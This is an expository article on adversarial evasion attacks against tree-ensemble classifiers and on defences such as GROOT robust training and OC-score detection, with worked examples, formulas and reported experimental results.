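# Proactive and reactive defences against evasion attacks on tree ensembles

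## How tree ensembles are evaded, and two places to defend them

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds are random forests, which average trees grown on random samples of the training data, and gradient-boosted trees, which add trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. XGBoost is a popular software package for boosting. Tree ensembles do well on tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements, and companies use them to detect fraud, malicious links and hostile network traffic.

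An evasion attack alters an input at prediction time so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input, called an adversarial example, is close to one that the model classifies correctly. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the idea to 2004, when researchers tricked linear spam filters with a few changes to the text of an email. Work on tree ensembles came later, and Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, knew of only one earlier paper on evading them. In their tests on handwritten digits, boosted trees and random forests had competitive accuracy but were the most brittle of the models compared, which included a deep neural network.

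### Trees, leaves and boxes

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold ("is A less than 3?") and sends the input left if yes and right if no, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An additive ensemble passes the same input down every tree and sums the numbers in the leaves it reaches. A random forest averages them instead, which only rescales the result. With two classes, the ensemble predicts one label if the sum is above a cut-off and the other if it is below. Boosted trees usually also pass the sum through a logistic function to get a probability.

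*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two small trees over a single feature, A. One tree splits at 3, and the other at 4 and 8. The table below uses invented leaf values and a cut-off at zero.

| Value of A | Leaf value, tree 1 | Leaf value, tree 2 | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 3 | −1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | negative |
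| from 3 to just under 4 | +1 | +0.8 | +1.8 | positive |
| from 4 to just under 8 | +1 | −4 | −3 | negative |
| 8 or more | +1 | +2 | +3 | positive |

Two leaves in one tree and three in the other make six pairs, but the table has only four rows because A cannot be both below 3 and at least 4. An input's output configuration is the ordered list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. All inputs with the same output configuration lie in one region. Because every test compares a single feature with a threshold, that region is a box, defined by an interval for each feature. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) gives an example with three trees over age, height and body-mass index (BMI), in which one box contains everyone younger than 40 and shorter than 200 cm with a BMI under 28.

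The boxes cover the whole input space without overlapping, and the model's output is constant inside each box. In the table, moving A from 3.1 to 3.9 changes nothing, but moving it from 3.9 to 4 drops the sum from +1.8 to −3. A real ensemble has many more such box edges. Trees often reuse the same informative features, so a small shift in one feature can cross thresholds in several trees at once, and each crossing changes a leaf value. To evade the model, an attacker needs to replace enough leaves that favour the right class with leaves that favour the wrong one.

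The number of boxes grows fast. Devos and colleagues trained XGBoost on a California housing dataset with eight features and about 20,600 rows. With only eight trees, none deeper than five levels, the ensemble had 385,214 possible output configurations. Even if every row sat in its own box, about 95% of the boxes would be empty. The model still gives a label in each empty box by summing leaf values it learned from inputs in other boxes.

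### What counts as an evasion attack

Write T(x) for the label that the ensemble T gives to an input x, and suppose that this label is correct. An adversarial example for x is then an input x̃ such that

T(x̃) ≠ T(x) and ‖x̃ − x‖ < ε.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker is assumed to be able to make. The bars stand for a measure of distance, and Kantchelian and colleagues use four such measures. L0 counts how many features changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature.

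Tests of tree ensembles commonly use L-infinity, which lets the attacker change every feature at once, each by up to ε, so the permitted inputs fill a box centred on x. An attack exists exactly when this box overlaps one of the ensemble's boxes that has the wrong label. In the table, an input with A = 3.4 is correctly labelled positive. A budget of 0.3 covers the values from 3.1 to 3.7, which contain no threshold, so no attack can succeed. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can reach values just under 3, and the label can flip. Similarly, in the three-tree example, for a person aged 60, 180 cm tall and with a BMI of 21, changes of up to 5 in each feature leave only one reachable leaf per tree, so the output cannot change.

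This definition treats every change of label as an error, which makes sense only if ε is too small to change the true answer. Whether it is small enough is a judgement about the application. The size of ε can also be interpreted only relative to the scale of the features. Devos and colleagues rescale each feature to its observed range, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of that range. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) measures ε in standard deviations. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) uses standardised logarithms, on which a budget of 0.2 lets an attacker roughly double a typical feature. L-infinity is no help for yes-or-no features, because any change to them has size 1.

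The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including every threshold and leaf value, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the predictions. The assumption about which features the attacker can change gets less attention, but it seems to matter a great deal.

Zaro trained a random forest and XGBoost to detect attacks in records of network traffic, and let the attacker change only 42 of the 82 features. The attacker's machine can influence these features, which include packet sizes and timing. The victim's replies and the protocol flags stayed fixed. An exact search looked for any permitted change that would hide an attack from the detector. With a budget of ε = 0.2, it proved that no such change exists for at least 99.8% of the attack records with the random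 forest and 100.0% with XGBoost. At ε = 0.5, which Zaro describes as more a stress test than a realistic attacker, the figures were at least 98.8% and 99.3%.

Kantchelian and colleagues found tree ensembles much more brittle than this in 2016, also using an exact search, but on digit images in which any pixel could change. Zaro suggests, but has not verified, that the difference arises because many of the trees' splits use features the attacker can't change. The two studies also differ in data and scale, so the restriction on features may account for only part of the gap. Still, a kind of tree ensemble that is easy to evade under one threat model may not be easy to evade under a tighter one.

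### How the test attacks work

Researchers usually attack neural networks by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. A tree ensemble has no such direction, because its output is constant inside each box, where the gradient is zero, and jumps at the edges.

Ignoring this can make a weak model look strong. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost with ZOO, a black-box method that estimates gradients by changing each feature slightly and recording how the output responds. They scored robustness by averaging accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. On a dataset of phishing links, XGBoost scored 0.980 under ZOO, compared with an accuracy of 0.981 with no attack. The same model scored 0.362 under Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that increase the error. Giving ZOO ten times as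 many iterations did not lower XGBoost's score. Each figure comes from a single run on 300 test examples, and the methods did not get equal numbers of queries, but neither limitation is likely to explain such a wide gap. ZOO did somewhat better against a random forest (0.915), where averaging makes the steps in the output smaller.

Attacks designed for trees search among boxes instead. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ensemble ever outputs a given label is NP-complete. Finding the nearest adversarial example is therefore NP-hard, and no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make every clause in a list true, where each clause has three variables. Each clause becomes a small tree. The one path on which the clause is false ends in a leaf worth minus the total number of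 clauses, and every other leaf is worth 1. A single false clause therefore makes the sum negative, so the ensemble can output a positive sum only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. This result covers the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles produced by ordinary training may be much easier to attack. They then attack such ensembles in the same paper.

Four attacks recur in tests of defences.

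**Exact search.** Kantchelian and colleagues translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a standard solver. The program has a 0-or-1 variable for each threshold test and another variable for each leaf. One group of constraints keeps the tests consistent. In the two-tree example, if A is below 3, it must also be below 4 and below 8. Another group activates the one leaf in each tree that agrees with the tests on its path. A last constraint puts the sum of the active leaf values on the wrong side of the cut-off. The solver then minimises the distance to the original input. Because it finds the true minimum, a distance greater than ε proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

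**LT-attack.** The exact method can be slow. LT-attack, introduced by Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, is faster but does not guarantee the smallest change. It starts from an input that already has the wrong label, possibly far from the original, and notes its output configuration. It then considers the configurations that differ in exactly one tree's leaf, discards those whose box is empty or has the right label, and moves to the one whose box is closest to the original input. It repeats this until no such move brings it closer. Each round is fast because finding the nearest point of a box takes one pass over the features, and the algorithm only needs to check trees whose thresholds currently keep the box from being closer to the original input. On an ensemble for the MNIST digit images with 200 trees for each of ten classes, LT-attack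 took 0.237 seconds per example, against 375 seconds for the exact solver, and found a change 2.07 times as large as the optimum. SignOPT, a general black-box method, took 3.7 seconds and needed a change 13.93 times the optimum. Because LT-attack is not exact, its failure to find an attack within ε does not prove that none exists.

**Veritas**, by Devos and colleagues, searches for the highest output the ensemble can give for the wrong class inside a fixed attacker's box, rather than for the smallest change that flips the label. It builds an output configuration one tree at a time. It scores each partial configuration by adding the leaf values chosen so far to the best leaf value still possible in every remaining tree, and it always extends the one with the highest score. That score is never too low, so the search always has a valid upper bound on the output. A variant that gives less weight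 to the values assumed for the remaining trees reaches complete configurations sooner, and these supply a lower bound and a concrete input. If the upper bound is below the cut-off for the wrong class, no attack exists in the box. If the lower bound is above it, the search has found an attack.

Andriushchenko and Hein introduced the **Cube** attack in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), designing it to be fast enough to run during training. It uses only the model's output. At each step it changes a random subset of the features and keeps the change if the model's margin for the correct label shrinks. The result is always at a corner of the box of permitted changes. They argue that searching only the corners is reasonable because, with a small budget, a region with the wrong label is unlikely to pass through the middle of the box and miss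 every corner.

The argument is plausible but not a proof, and Zaro provides a partial check. Worried that SimBA, a different corner-based attack, might step over split points, Zaro wrote a search that tries values just below and just above the thresholds inside the attacker's box. On Zaro's data, the corner-based search missed very little. At ε = 0.2, the random forest detected 99.7% of the altered attack records under the threshold search and 99.8% under the corner-based search, while XGBoost detected 99.7% under both.

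### Barely wrong and confidently wrong

These attacks also differ in how confident they make the model in the wrong label, which matters for detectors. For the earlier input with A = 3.4, both kinds of attack can produce an adversarial example within a generous budget of 1. An attack that minimises distance moves A to just under 3. The sum becomes −0.2, which a logistic function converts to 55% confidence in the wrong label. An attack that maximises the error moves A to 4, where the sum is −3 and the model is 95% confident in the wrong label.

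The exact method and LT-attack minimise distance, so they tend to produce low-confidence errors, just across the decision boundary. Veritas produces high-confidence errors because it maximises the wrong output. Cube does too, because it keeps pushing the margin down for a fixed number of steps. Devos and colleagues saw this split when they plotted XGBoost's confidences under all four attacks, and they also found that XGBoost is very confident on most ordinary inputs. Low confidence is therefore suspicious in itself and can reveal an attack.

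Security researchers had argued for the harder test well before this. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, observe that a defender can defeat an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary by moving the boundary slightly, though this causes more false alarms. A smarter attacker will aim for the most confident error available. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial changes should be as small as possible. In their view, minimal changes are good for measuring a model's sensitivity, but a security test should let the attacker do the most damage possible within a fixed budget of changes.

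The distinction hardly matters for a hardened model, because adversarial accuracy (the share of inputs that keep their correct label under the worst change within the budget) counts an error made with 55% confidence the same as one made with 95%. But it can decide the result for a detector, because one that only flags uncertain predictions will look excellent if the test contains only distance-minimising attacks.

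### Changing the model, or watching its inputs

A proactive defence changes the model before deployment so that small alterations to inputs change fewer predicted labels. GROOT (2021) does this for random forests by changing how each tree chooses its splits. A reactive defence keeps the deployed model unchanged and checks each incoming input for signs of an attack. OC-score (2023) does this by measuring how far an input's output configuration is from those of correctly classified training examples.

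Surveys of adversarial examples for neural networks use "proactive" and "reactive" in this sense. In *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Yuan and colleagues class training on adversarial examples and building more robust classifiers as proactive. They class detecting adversarial inputs as reactive, along with methods that try to clean an input before the model receives it. The usage spread to later papers such as *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2020), which describes the two categories in nearly the same terms.

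In an older computer security usage, "proactive" and "reactive" describe whether the defender waits for real attacks, not where in the system the defence sits. Biggio and colleagues describe a reactive arms race in which each side answers the other's last move. A spammer learns that a filter blocks the word "cheap" and writes "che4p" instead. The filter's designer collects the new messages and retrains the filter to count "che4p" as spam, so the spammer changes the wording again. A proactive designer imagines the attacker, simulates the likely attacks and builds in countermeasures before the filter goes live.

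OC-score is reactive by the surveys' definition, because it works on a finished model at prediction time, but proactive by the security definition, because it anticipates attacks. It compares inputs with a reference set that holds only correctly classified training examples, so it needs no record of past attacks and can flag the first one. Biggio and Roli list the rejection of inputs that lie far from the training data among proactive defences, next to robust training. GROOT is proactive by both definitions, because it prepares for a hypothetical attacker during training. Retraining on adversarial inputs collected in the field changes the model, so it resembles the surveys' proactive defences, but it is reactive in the security sense because it responds to attacks that have already happened. A list of signatures of known spam images, placed in front of an unchanged filter, is reactive by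 both definitions.

Even people who use the older sense disagree about how to classify defences. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, argue that most defences against adversarial examples are reactive in that sense. They propose other names for the split by location, calling defences around a model "guards" and those within it "defenses by design". Those names are arguably clearer, but "reactive" and "proactive" are common in the literature on adversarial examples, and below they have the surveys' meaning.

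A hardened ensemble returns a label for every input, just as an ordinary one does, so nothing marks the label as doubtful when an attack succeeds. A detector returns the ordinary model's label with a score for how suspicious the input is, which Devos and colleagues describe as a secondary output. If the score exceeds the operator's threshold, the system abstains, withholding the label and passing the input to a person or a fallback rule. Detection does not by itself recover the right label. It also introduces a new kind of error, because it can flag a legitimate but unusual input that the model had labelled correctly.

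Some methods are hard to classify as proactive or reactive. Cleaning an input before classification happens at prediction time, but it labels every input and never needs to abstain. Yuan and colleagues describe detectors that also change the model. One adds an outlier class to the original network, and another trains the network so that adversarial inputs are easier to detect later. They also classify formal verification as reactive because it examines a finished network, although a proof that a model is robust around some input neither changes the model nor monitors incoming inputs. For tree ensembles, a detector can do most of its computation offline. Before deployment, someone could map the regions where a small change flips the finished ensemble's label, then at prediction time only check whether an input falls in one of them. OC-score also builds its reference set offline.

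A workable rule for such cases is to check whether the defence changes the ensemble that issues the labels. If it does not, the defence is reactive, however much preparation it took. A method that changes the ensemble and adds a detector is both proactive and reactive. A defender can also combine a separate proactive defence with a reactive one. Devos and colleagues, for example, ran OC-score on GROOT forests as well as on ordinary ones.

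## How GROOT grows trees that are harder to evade

Ordinary tree learning chooses the splits that best separate the training examples, regardless of how close those examples lie to the threshold. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the danger with ten points on a plane. A horizontal line classifies eight of them correctly, but all eight lie so close to it that an attacker with a small budget can push them across, which cuts accuracy from 80% to 0%. A vertical line classifies only seven correctly, but the attacker can't push any of those seven across, so accuracy stays at 70%. Ordinary learning picks the horizontal line because it is more accurate when there is no attack.

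Chen and colleagues therefore proposed scoring each split by how well it does after the attacker's worst move. GROOT, short for Growing Robust Trees, uses the same idea but computes the worst move much faster. Vos and Verwer presented it for both single trees and random forests in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021). The algorithm began in a master's thesis by Vos, whose doctoral dissertation, *Decision Tree Learning* (2025), gives a later account with detailed results.

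### Describing the attacker

The thesis *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models* (Vos, 2020) gives an example about payment fraud. An ordinary tree might learn that customers who often make large transactions are likely to be fraudsters. A fraudster who discovers this rule can evade it by making smaller transactions. If the learning algorithm had accounted for how easily attackers can change the amounts, it could have split on something harder to fake.

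GROOT's user specifies how far an attacker can move each feature with a pair of numbers (εl, εr). The attacker can lower the feature by up to εl and raise it by up to εr. For example, (0, 0) means that the attacker can't change the feature, and (0, ∞) means that the attacker can raise it without limit but never lower it. If every feature has the same ε in both directions, the threat model is an L-infinity budget. In general, the inputs the attacker can reach form a box around the original input, but the sides can have different lengths and the original input need not be at the centre.

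The user also specifies which classes may contain attackers. In spam filtering, for example, spammers want their messages to be accepted, but ordinary senders have no reason to disguise theirs as spam. Earlier methods for robust trees assumed that everyone tries to evade the model, which makes the learning problem harder than necessary when only some people do.

### Scoring a split

Like ordinary algorithms, GROOT builds a tree from the top down. At each node it tries many thresholds on each feature, keeps the split with the best score and repeats the process on the two resulting groups. The score comes from the Gini impurity, which for a group of n0 benign and n1 malicious examples is

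G(n0, n1) = 1 − (n0 / (n0 + n1))² − (n1 / (n0 + n1))².

This is the chance that two random draws from the group, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix. A split that sends l0 benign and l1 malicious examples left, and r0 and r1 right, gets the average impurity of the two sides, weighted by their sizes:

S(l0, l1, r0, r1) = [(l0 + l1)·G(l0, l1) + (r0 + r1)·G(r0, r1)] / (l0 + l1 + r0 + r1).

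A lower S is better. An ordinary algorithm computes S from the data as they are. GROOT first works out which examples the attacker could move across the threshold. L0 and L1 denote the benign and malicious examples that stay on the left whatever the attacker does, R0 and R1 those that stay on the right, and I0 and I1 those close enough to the threshold to end up on either side.

Suppose that only malicious examples move, so that the benign ones all count as fixed. If x of the I1 movable examples end up on the left and the rest on the right, the score becomes S(L0, L1 + x, R0, R1 + I1 − x). The attacker wants the x that makes this as high as possible. Trying every value would take longer the more movable examples there are, but a preprint of the GROOT paper, Vos and Verwer (2020), gives a formula for the peak:

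x′ = (L0·R1 + L0·I1 − L1·R0) / (L0 + R0).

Rearranging the formula gives (L1 + x′)/L0 = (R1 + I1 − x′)/R0, so x′ is the number that makes the ratio of malicious to benign examples equal on both sides. Such a split doesn't separate the two classes at all, which is the best outcome for the attacker.

Often x′ lies outside the range from 0 to I1, because the attacker has too few movable examples to ruin the split completely. GROOT then uses the end of the range nearer to x′, which is the worst permitted value because the score is concave in x, rising to a single peak and then falling. If x′ is within the range but not a whole number, GROOT checks the whole numbers on either side.

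Here is a worked example with 10 benign and 10 malicious training examples. Split A has 8 benign and 1 malicious example fixed on the left, and 2 benign and 5 malicious fixed on the right. The other 4 malicious examples are on the right but close enough to the threshold to cross it. The formula gives x′ = (8·5 + 8·4 − 1·2)/(8 + 2) = 7. Moving 7 malicious examples to the left would leave 8 of each class on the left and 2 of each on the right. Only 4 can move, so the attacker moves all 4. Split B uses a different feature, and no example is close enough to its threshold to cross.

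| | Split A, no attack | Split A, under attack | Split B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left side (benign, malicious) | 8, 1 | 8, 5 | 7, 2 |
| Right side (benign, malicious) | 2, 9 | 2, 5 | 3, 8 |
| Score S | 0.2525 | 0.4505 | 0.3737 |
| Accuracy of a tree with only this split | 85% | 65% | 75% |

Ordinary learning picks A because its score of 0.2525 is lower than B's 0.3737. GROOT scores A at 0.4505 instead, so it picks B. On these 20 examples, choosing B over A lowers clean accuracy by ten percentage points and raises adversarial accuracy by ten points.

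When both classes can move, the attacker chooses two numbers: x malicious and y benign examples to place on the left. Many pairs make the ratios equal, and they form a line:

y = [L1·(R0 + I0) − L0·(R1 + I1) + (L0 + R0 + I0)·x] / (L1 + R1 + I1).

To minimise the number of moves, GROOT takes the point on this line closest to the current arrangement and rounds it to whole numbers. If either number is out of range, GROOT again replaces it with the nearest permitted value. This replacement gives the exact worst case when one class moves. When two classes move, the result can fall slightly short of the worst case, because the line may still cross the permitted region elsewhere.

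### Why this is fast

The exact method of Chen and colleagues optimises a similar worst-case score, but it steps through the movable examples one at a time, so scoring a single threshold takes time proportional to n, the number of training examples. They considered this too slow for boosting and used an approximation that checks four representative cases. GROOT's formula uses only the six counts, so the time to score a threshold doesn't depend on n.

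GROOT tries more thresholds than ordinary tree learning because its counts change when the threshold passes an example and also when it enters or leaves the range over which the attacker can move that example. For an example at 0.4 that the attacker can move by 0.1 either way, GROOT scores thresholds at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With n examples, this makes at most 3n candidates per feature. Sorting them takes the most time, and the total time per feature grows as n log n, as it does for an ordinary tree.

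GROOT takes longer to find splits on categorical features than on numerical ones. Vos and Verwer found no quick way to divide categories robustly between two branches, so GROOT tries every possible division. The time this takes doubles with each additional category, which is acceptable when a feature has only a few.

### Passing examples down the tree

After choosing a split, an ordinary algorithm sends each example down the branch that matches its feature value. GROOT instead sends the examples an attacker can move down the branch the attacker would choose. If GROOT did choose split A, the 4 movable malicious examples would go down the left branch, where it would have to try to separate them from the benign examples.

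The formula gives only the number of movable examples on each side, so GROOT still has to choose which ones to move to the other side. It moves as few as possible and chooses them at random. Vos and Verwer considered moving those closest to the threshold, but these might be similar in other features too, and moving them together could bias the splits further down. Because the choice is random, two runs on the same data can produce different trees.

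GROOT combines such trees into a random forest in the usual way. At each node, it looks for a split among a random √f of the f features, which keeps the trees from resembling each other too closely. The trees grow without a depth limit. GROOT calculates the worst case separately for each tree, so training doesn't account for how one altered input would affect all the trees at once.

### The share of attackers who bother

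Some malicious users won't try to evade the model. For instance, only a fraction of malware authors will rewrite their code to get past a particular detector. The thesis and the 2020 preprint therefore include a parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, for the share of movable examples that actually move. GROOT multiplies I0 and I1 by ρ and counts the remaining movable examples as fixed on their current side. With ρ = 0 the score is the ordinary one, and with ρ = 1 every attacker who can evade the split does.

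In the worked example with ρ = 0.5, 2 of the 4 movable examples cross. Split A then has 8 benign and 3 malicious examples on the left, and 2 benign and 7 malicious on the right. These are split B's counts with the classes and sides swapped, so both splits score 0.3737. GROOT picks A if ρ is below 0.5 and B if it is above.

Vos and Verwer seem to have dropped ρ for the 2021 paper, since neither its abstract nor the dissertation chapter based on it mentions the parameter. GROOT still lets users choose which classes attack. The preprint's experiments used ρ = 1 anyway, so the published results don't show how well the parameter works in GROOT's final form. The idea still seems sensible, because a model trained for constant attack gives up clean accuracy even when there is no attack.

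### Results for single trees

The 2020 preprint compares four ways of growing a tree up to four levels deep on 14 public datasets. The four are ordinary learning, GROOT, the faster approximation by Chen and colleagues, and TREANT, an earlier method that directly minimises the model's error under attack. The attacker can move every feature by up to 0.1 in examples of either class. The table shows adversarial accuracy for five of the datasets and the average over all 14.

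| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Chen and colleagues | TREANT | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote authentication | 93.0% | 92.9% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Haberman | 72.2% | 72.2% | 70.6% | 72.2% |
| Parkinsons | 17.4% | 80.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Sonar | 4.9% | 33.6% | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| Spambase | 34.0% | 84.3% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| Average of all 14 | 55.9% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.9% |

Robust training helps a great deal on Parkinsons and Spambase, but on Haberman an ordinary tree is already as robust as GROOT's. Vos and Verwer explain that some datasets have useful features whose values lie further apart than the attacker's budget, so an ordinary tree happens to choose safe splits.

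GROOT and TREANT perform about equally well. Their average difference of 0.3 points means little when the results for a single dataset often vary by several points between test folds. On the sonar dataset, GROOT's 43.2% is a large improvement on 4.9%, but it is still worse than giving every input the label of the larger class. A model that does this can't be evaded, and with two classes it always gets at least 50% right.

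The later experiments, in Vos's dissertation, use 13 of the same datasets and a different version of the breast-cancer data. The attacker's budget ε is 0.1 for most datasets, on features scaled from 0 to 1, but it ranges from 0.05 for three datasets, including Spambase, to 0.3 for breast cancer. The attacker can still perturb samples from both classes. TREANT didn't finish on Spambase, so the comparison covers the other 13 datasets. GROOT and TREANT trees beat ordinary trees by about 33 points of adversarial accuracy. GROOT was just over one point ahead of TREANT on average, and the approximation by Chen and colleagues was about seven points behind them.

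### Results for forests

The same experiments also compared ensembles of 100 trees, using the exact search described earlier to decide whether any attack exists within the budget. GROOT forests had the best average rank (1.5) of the ten methods and the best or joint-best adversarial accuracy on 9 of the 13 datasets. Their average adversarial accuracy was about 2.5 points above that of provably robust boosting, the training method Andriushchenko and Hein published with the Cube attack. Forests grown with the approximation by Chen and colleagues were roughly five points behind these two.

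Surprisingly, GROOT forests were hardly more robust on these datasets than single GROOT trees, which had an average rank of 1.8, even though ordinary random forests beat ordinary trees by about five points on clean accuracy. A defender who wants a model that people can read may therefore lose little robustness by using one shallow GROOT tree. The more robust methods generally had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, by up to five points.

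The ranking depends partly on settings. Vos and Verwer mostly reused settings from earlier papers instead of tuning each method, and they suspect that tuning would improve the boosting method of Chen and colleagues, which did badly. They also limited TREANT's attacker to altering each feature once, which was necessary to match the L-infinity budget. TREANT did poorly without this limit, so the limit probably made the comparison fairer.

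Provably robust boosting did better on images. GROOT handles only two classes, so the tests compared handwritten 2s with 6s from MNIST, and sandals with sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The budget was 0.4, which lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 40% of its range.

| Images | Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
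| 2 or 6 | Ordinary random forest | 99.7% | 0.0% | 3.9 seconds |
| 2 or 6 | Forest, Chen and colleagues | 98.9% | 89.1% | 2.1 minutes |
| 2 or 6 | GROOT forest | 99.4% | 91.9% | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 or 6 | Provably robust boosting | 99.2% | 92.7% | 5.1 hours |
| Sandal or sneaker | Ordinary random forest | 95.8% | 0.0% | 5.9 seconds |
| Sandal or sneaker | Forest, Chen and colleagues | 90.0% | 52.6% | 4.3 minutes |
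| Sandal or sneaker | GROOT forest | 89.0% | 70.4% | 5.0 minutes |
| Sandal or sneaker | Provably robust boosting | 88.9% | 75.9% | 13.5 hours |

GROOT's robust training barely reduces clean accuracy on the digits. On the shoes, it reduces clean accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and nearly three in ten pictures remain vulnerable to attack.

### Training time

GROOT's clearest advantage is speed. On the tabular datasets, it grew single trees a thousand to a million times faster than TREANT, which is slow because it searches through all possible attacks, and their number grows exponentially. Vos and Verwer stopped TREANT's runs on Spambase after 24 hours. GROOT forests trained 100 to 1,000 times faster than provably robust boosting.

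Each method ran on one processor core in these timings, and Vos and Verwer switched off the boosting code's parallel options, according to the software's PyPI page, *GROOT*. They left those options on in the image tests, and GROOT was still more than 100 times faster than the boosting code. It was about as fast as the approximation by Chen and colleagues, which ran inside GROOT's code with a different score. Ordinary trees from the Scikit-learn library were faster than any of the robust methods.

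### What the method leaves open

Like ordinary tree learning, GROOT chooses one split at a time and never revises it. This greedy approach can fail badly. Suppose that an input is malicious when exactly one of two features is high, and that all four combinations are equally common. Two levels of splits can separate the classes perfectly, but any first split leaves an even mix on both sides, so the right one scores no better than the others. The dissertation shows GROOT failing to fit data of this kind. However, Vos also compared greedy methods with an exact one on small datasets and found that the greedy methods usually came close to the best possible tree.

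A related weakness is that greedy robust methods lose some of their advantage as trees get deeper, as Vos and Verwer found in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*. They also found that changing the labels of finished leaves can recover part of the lost advantage. GROOT forests are exposed to this weakness because their trees have no depth limit.

The attacker simulated in training also only approximates a real one. It tries to make each split as uninformative as possible, which isn't quite the same as causing the most errors, and each movable example goes down only one branch. A real attacker sees the finished tree and can pick any reachable leaf with the wrong label. GROOT's training scores therefore don't guarantee any level of adversarial accuracy, and *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* lists GROOT among the methods without provable robustness. The accuracies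 in the experiments are still sound for the inputs tested, because they come from exact checks on the finished models.

Checking whether an attacker can evade a single tree is easy. For each leaf with a wrong label, the check finds the point in the leaf's box nearest to the input and tests whether it is within the attacker's budget. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

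Checking every tree in this way doesn't show whether the forest is safe. For example, an attacker may be able to fool any one of three trees that vote on an input. If fooling the first requires raising a feature and fooling the others requires lowering it, the attacker can fool the forest by lowering it, because two wrong votes are enough. If fooling any one tree rules out fooling the other two, the forest keeps the right label. Checking the trees separately gives the same results in both cases, so the defender has to search the whole forest, which is NP-hard. The exact search usually takes seconds or minutes on boosted ensembles of small trees, but Vos warns that it can take hours on large forests of deep trees, the kind that GROOT grows.

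Finally, the user has to fix the threat model before training. If attackers have a larger budget than expected, or can change a feature the user marked as safe, the user has to train a new model. GROOT's boxes also can't represent a limit on the total change across features, such as when an attacker can alter any three features but no more. Robustness to one kind of change doesn't always carry over to another. Chen and colleagues point out that when Kantchelian and colleagues trained an ensemble to resist changes to a few features, it became noticeably easier to evade with small changes to many. But in the image tests, fooling GROOT's forests took changes to visibly more pixels than fooling provably robust boosting, even though GROOT's training had not aimed for this. Vos attributes the difference to the random selection of features at each node, which spreads the forest's splits over more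 of the image.

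## Other ways to change the model

GROOT changes only how splits are chosen in each tree. Other methods add attacked examples to the training data or correct the labels of a finished tree. Still others change the quantity that training minimises, or use a solver to construct the whole tree at once instead of growing it one split at a time.

### Adding attacks to the training data

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues tried the first of these on tree ensembles, using handwritten 2s and 6s, and called it adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, their program altered all 11,876 training images to attack the current ensemble. It tried to reduce the model's margin for the correct label as far as possible by changing up to 28 of an image's 784 pixels, too few to make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. It then fitted the next tree to the original and altered images together, all with their correct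 labels. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images, though each tree was fitted to no more than 24,000 images.

This needs a fast attack. The one used changes one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel that helps most. Running the ensemble on every possible change would take too long, so the program walks down each tree once and notes which single-pixel change would lead to each node. It abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two pixels. It then adds up each change's effect across the trees to find the best one.

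The hardened model made slightly fewer errors on clean test images than the ordinary boosted model (0.20% against 0.25%), although it needed trees six levels deep instead of four. It was also the most robust model in the comparison, measured by the number of pixels an attacker must change. The size of that gain is uncertain because the exact solver was still running after a day. Kantchelian and colleagues instead reported the best attack it could find in an hour, and an attack that changes fewer pixels may exist.

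### Scoring splits by the worst case

Robust splitting rules such as GROOT's simulate the attacker when scoring each split, so they need no attacked copies of the training examples. The earlier rule that Chen and colleagues built into XGBoost scores only four cases: the attacker moves nothing, moves every example it can to the left, moves every example it can to the right, or makes all the movable examples swap sides. The rule keeps the worst score.

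The true worst case can be a mixture that none of the four cases covers. Suppose a split has 5 benign examples on each side that the attacker can't move, and 10 malicious examples on the right that the attacker can. Its Gini score is 0.333 with no attack, and it is the same if the attacker moves all ten to the left. If the attacker moves only five, each side has 5 benign and 5 malicious examples, so the score rises to 0.5 and the split is useless. A rule that checks only the four cases would still rate it at 0.333.

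The approximation nevertheless helped a lot on some data. On the 2s and 6s, the average smallest change that fooled the boosted model grew from 0.064 of the pixel range to 0.315, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. The trade-off was much worse on the cod-rna dataset, where the average smallest change grew only from 0.034 to 0.054 and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. Chen and colleagues also found that simply growing shallower trees did not achieve the same robustness.

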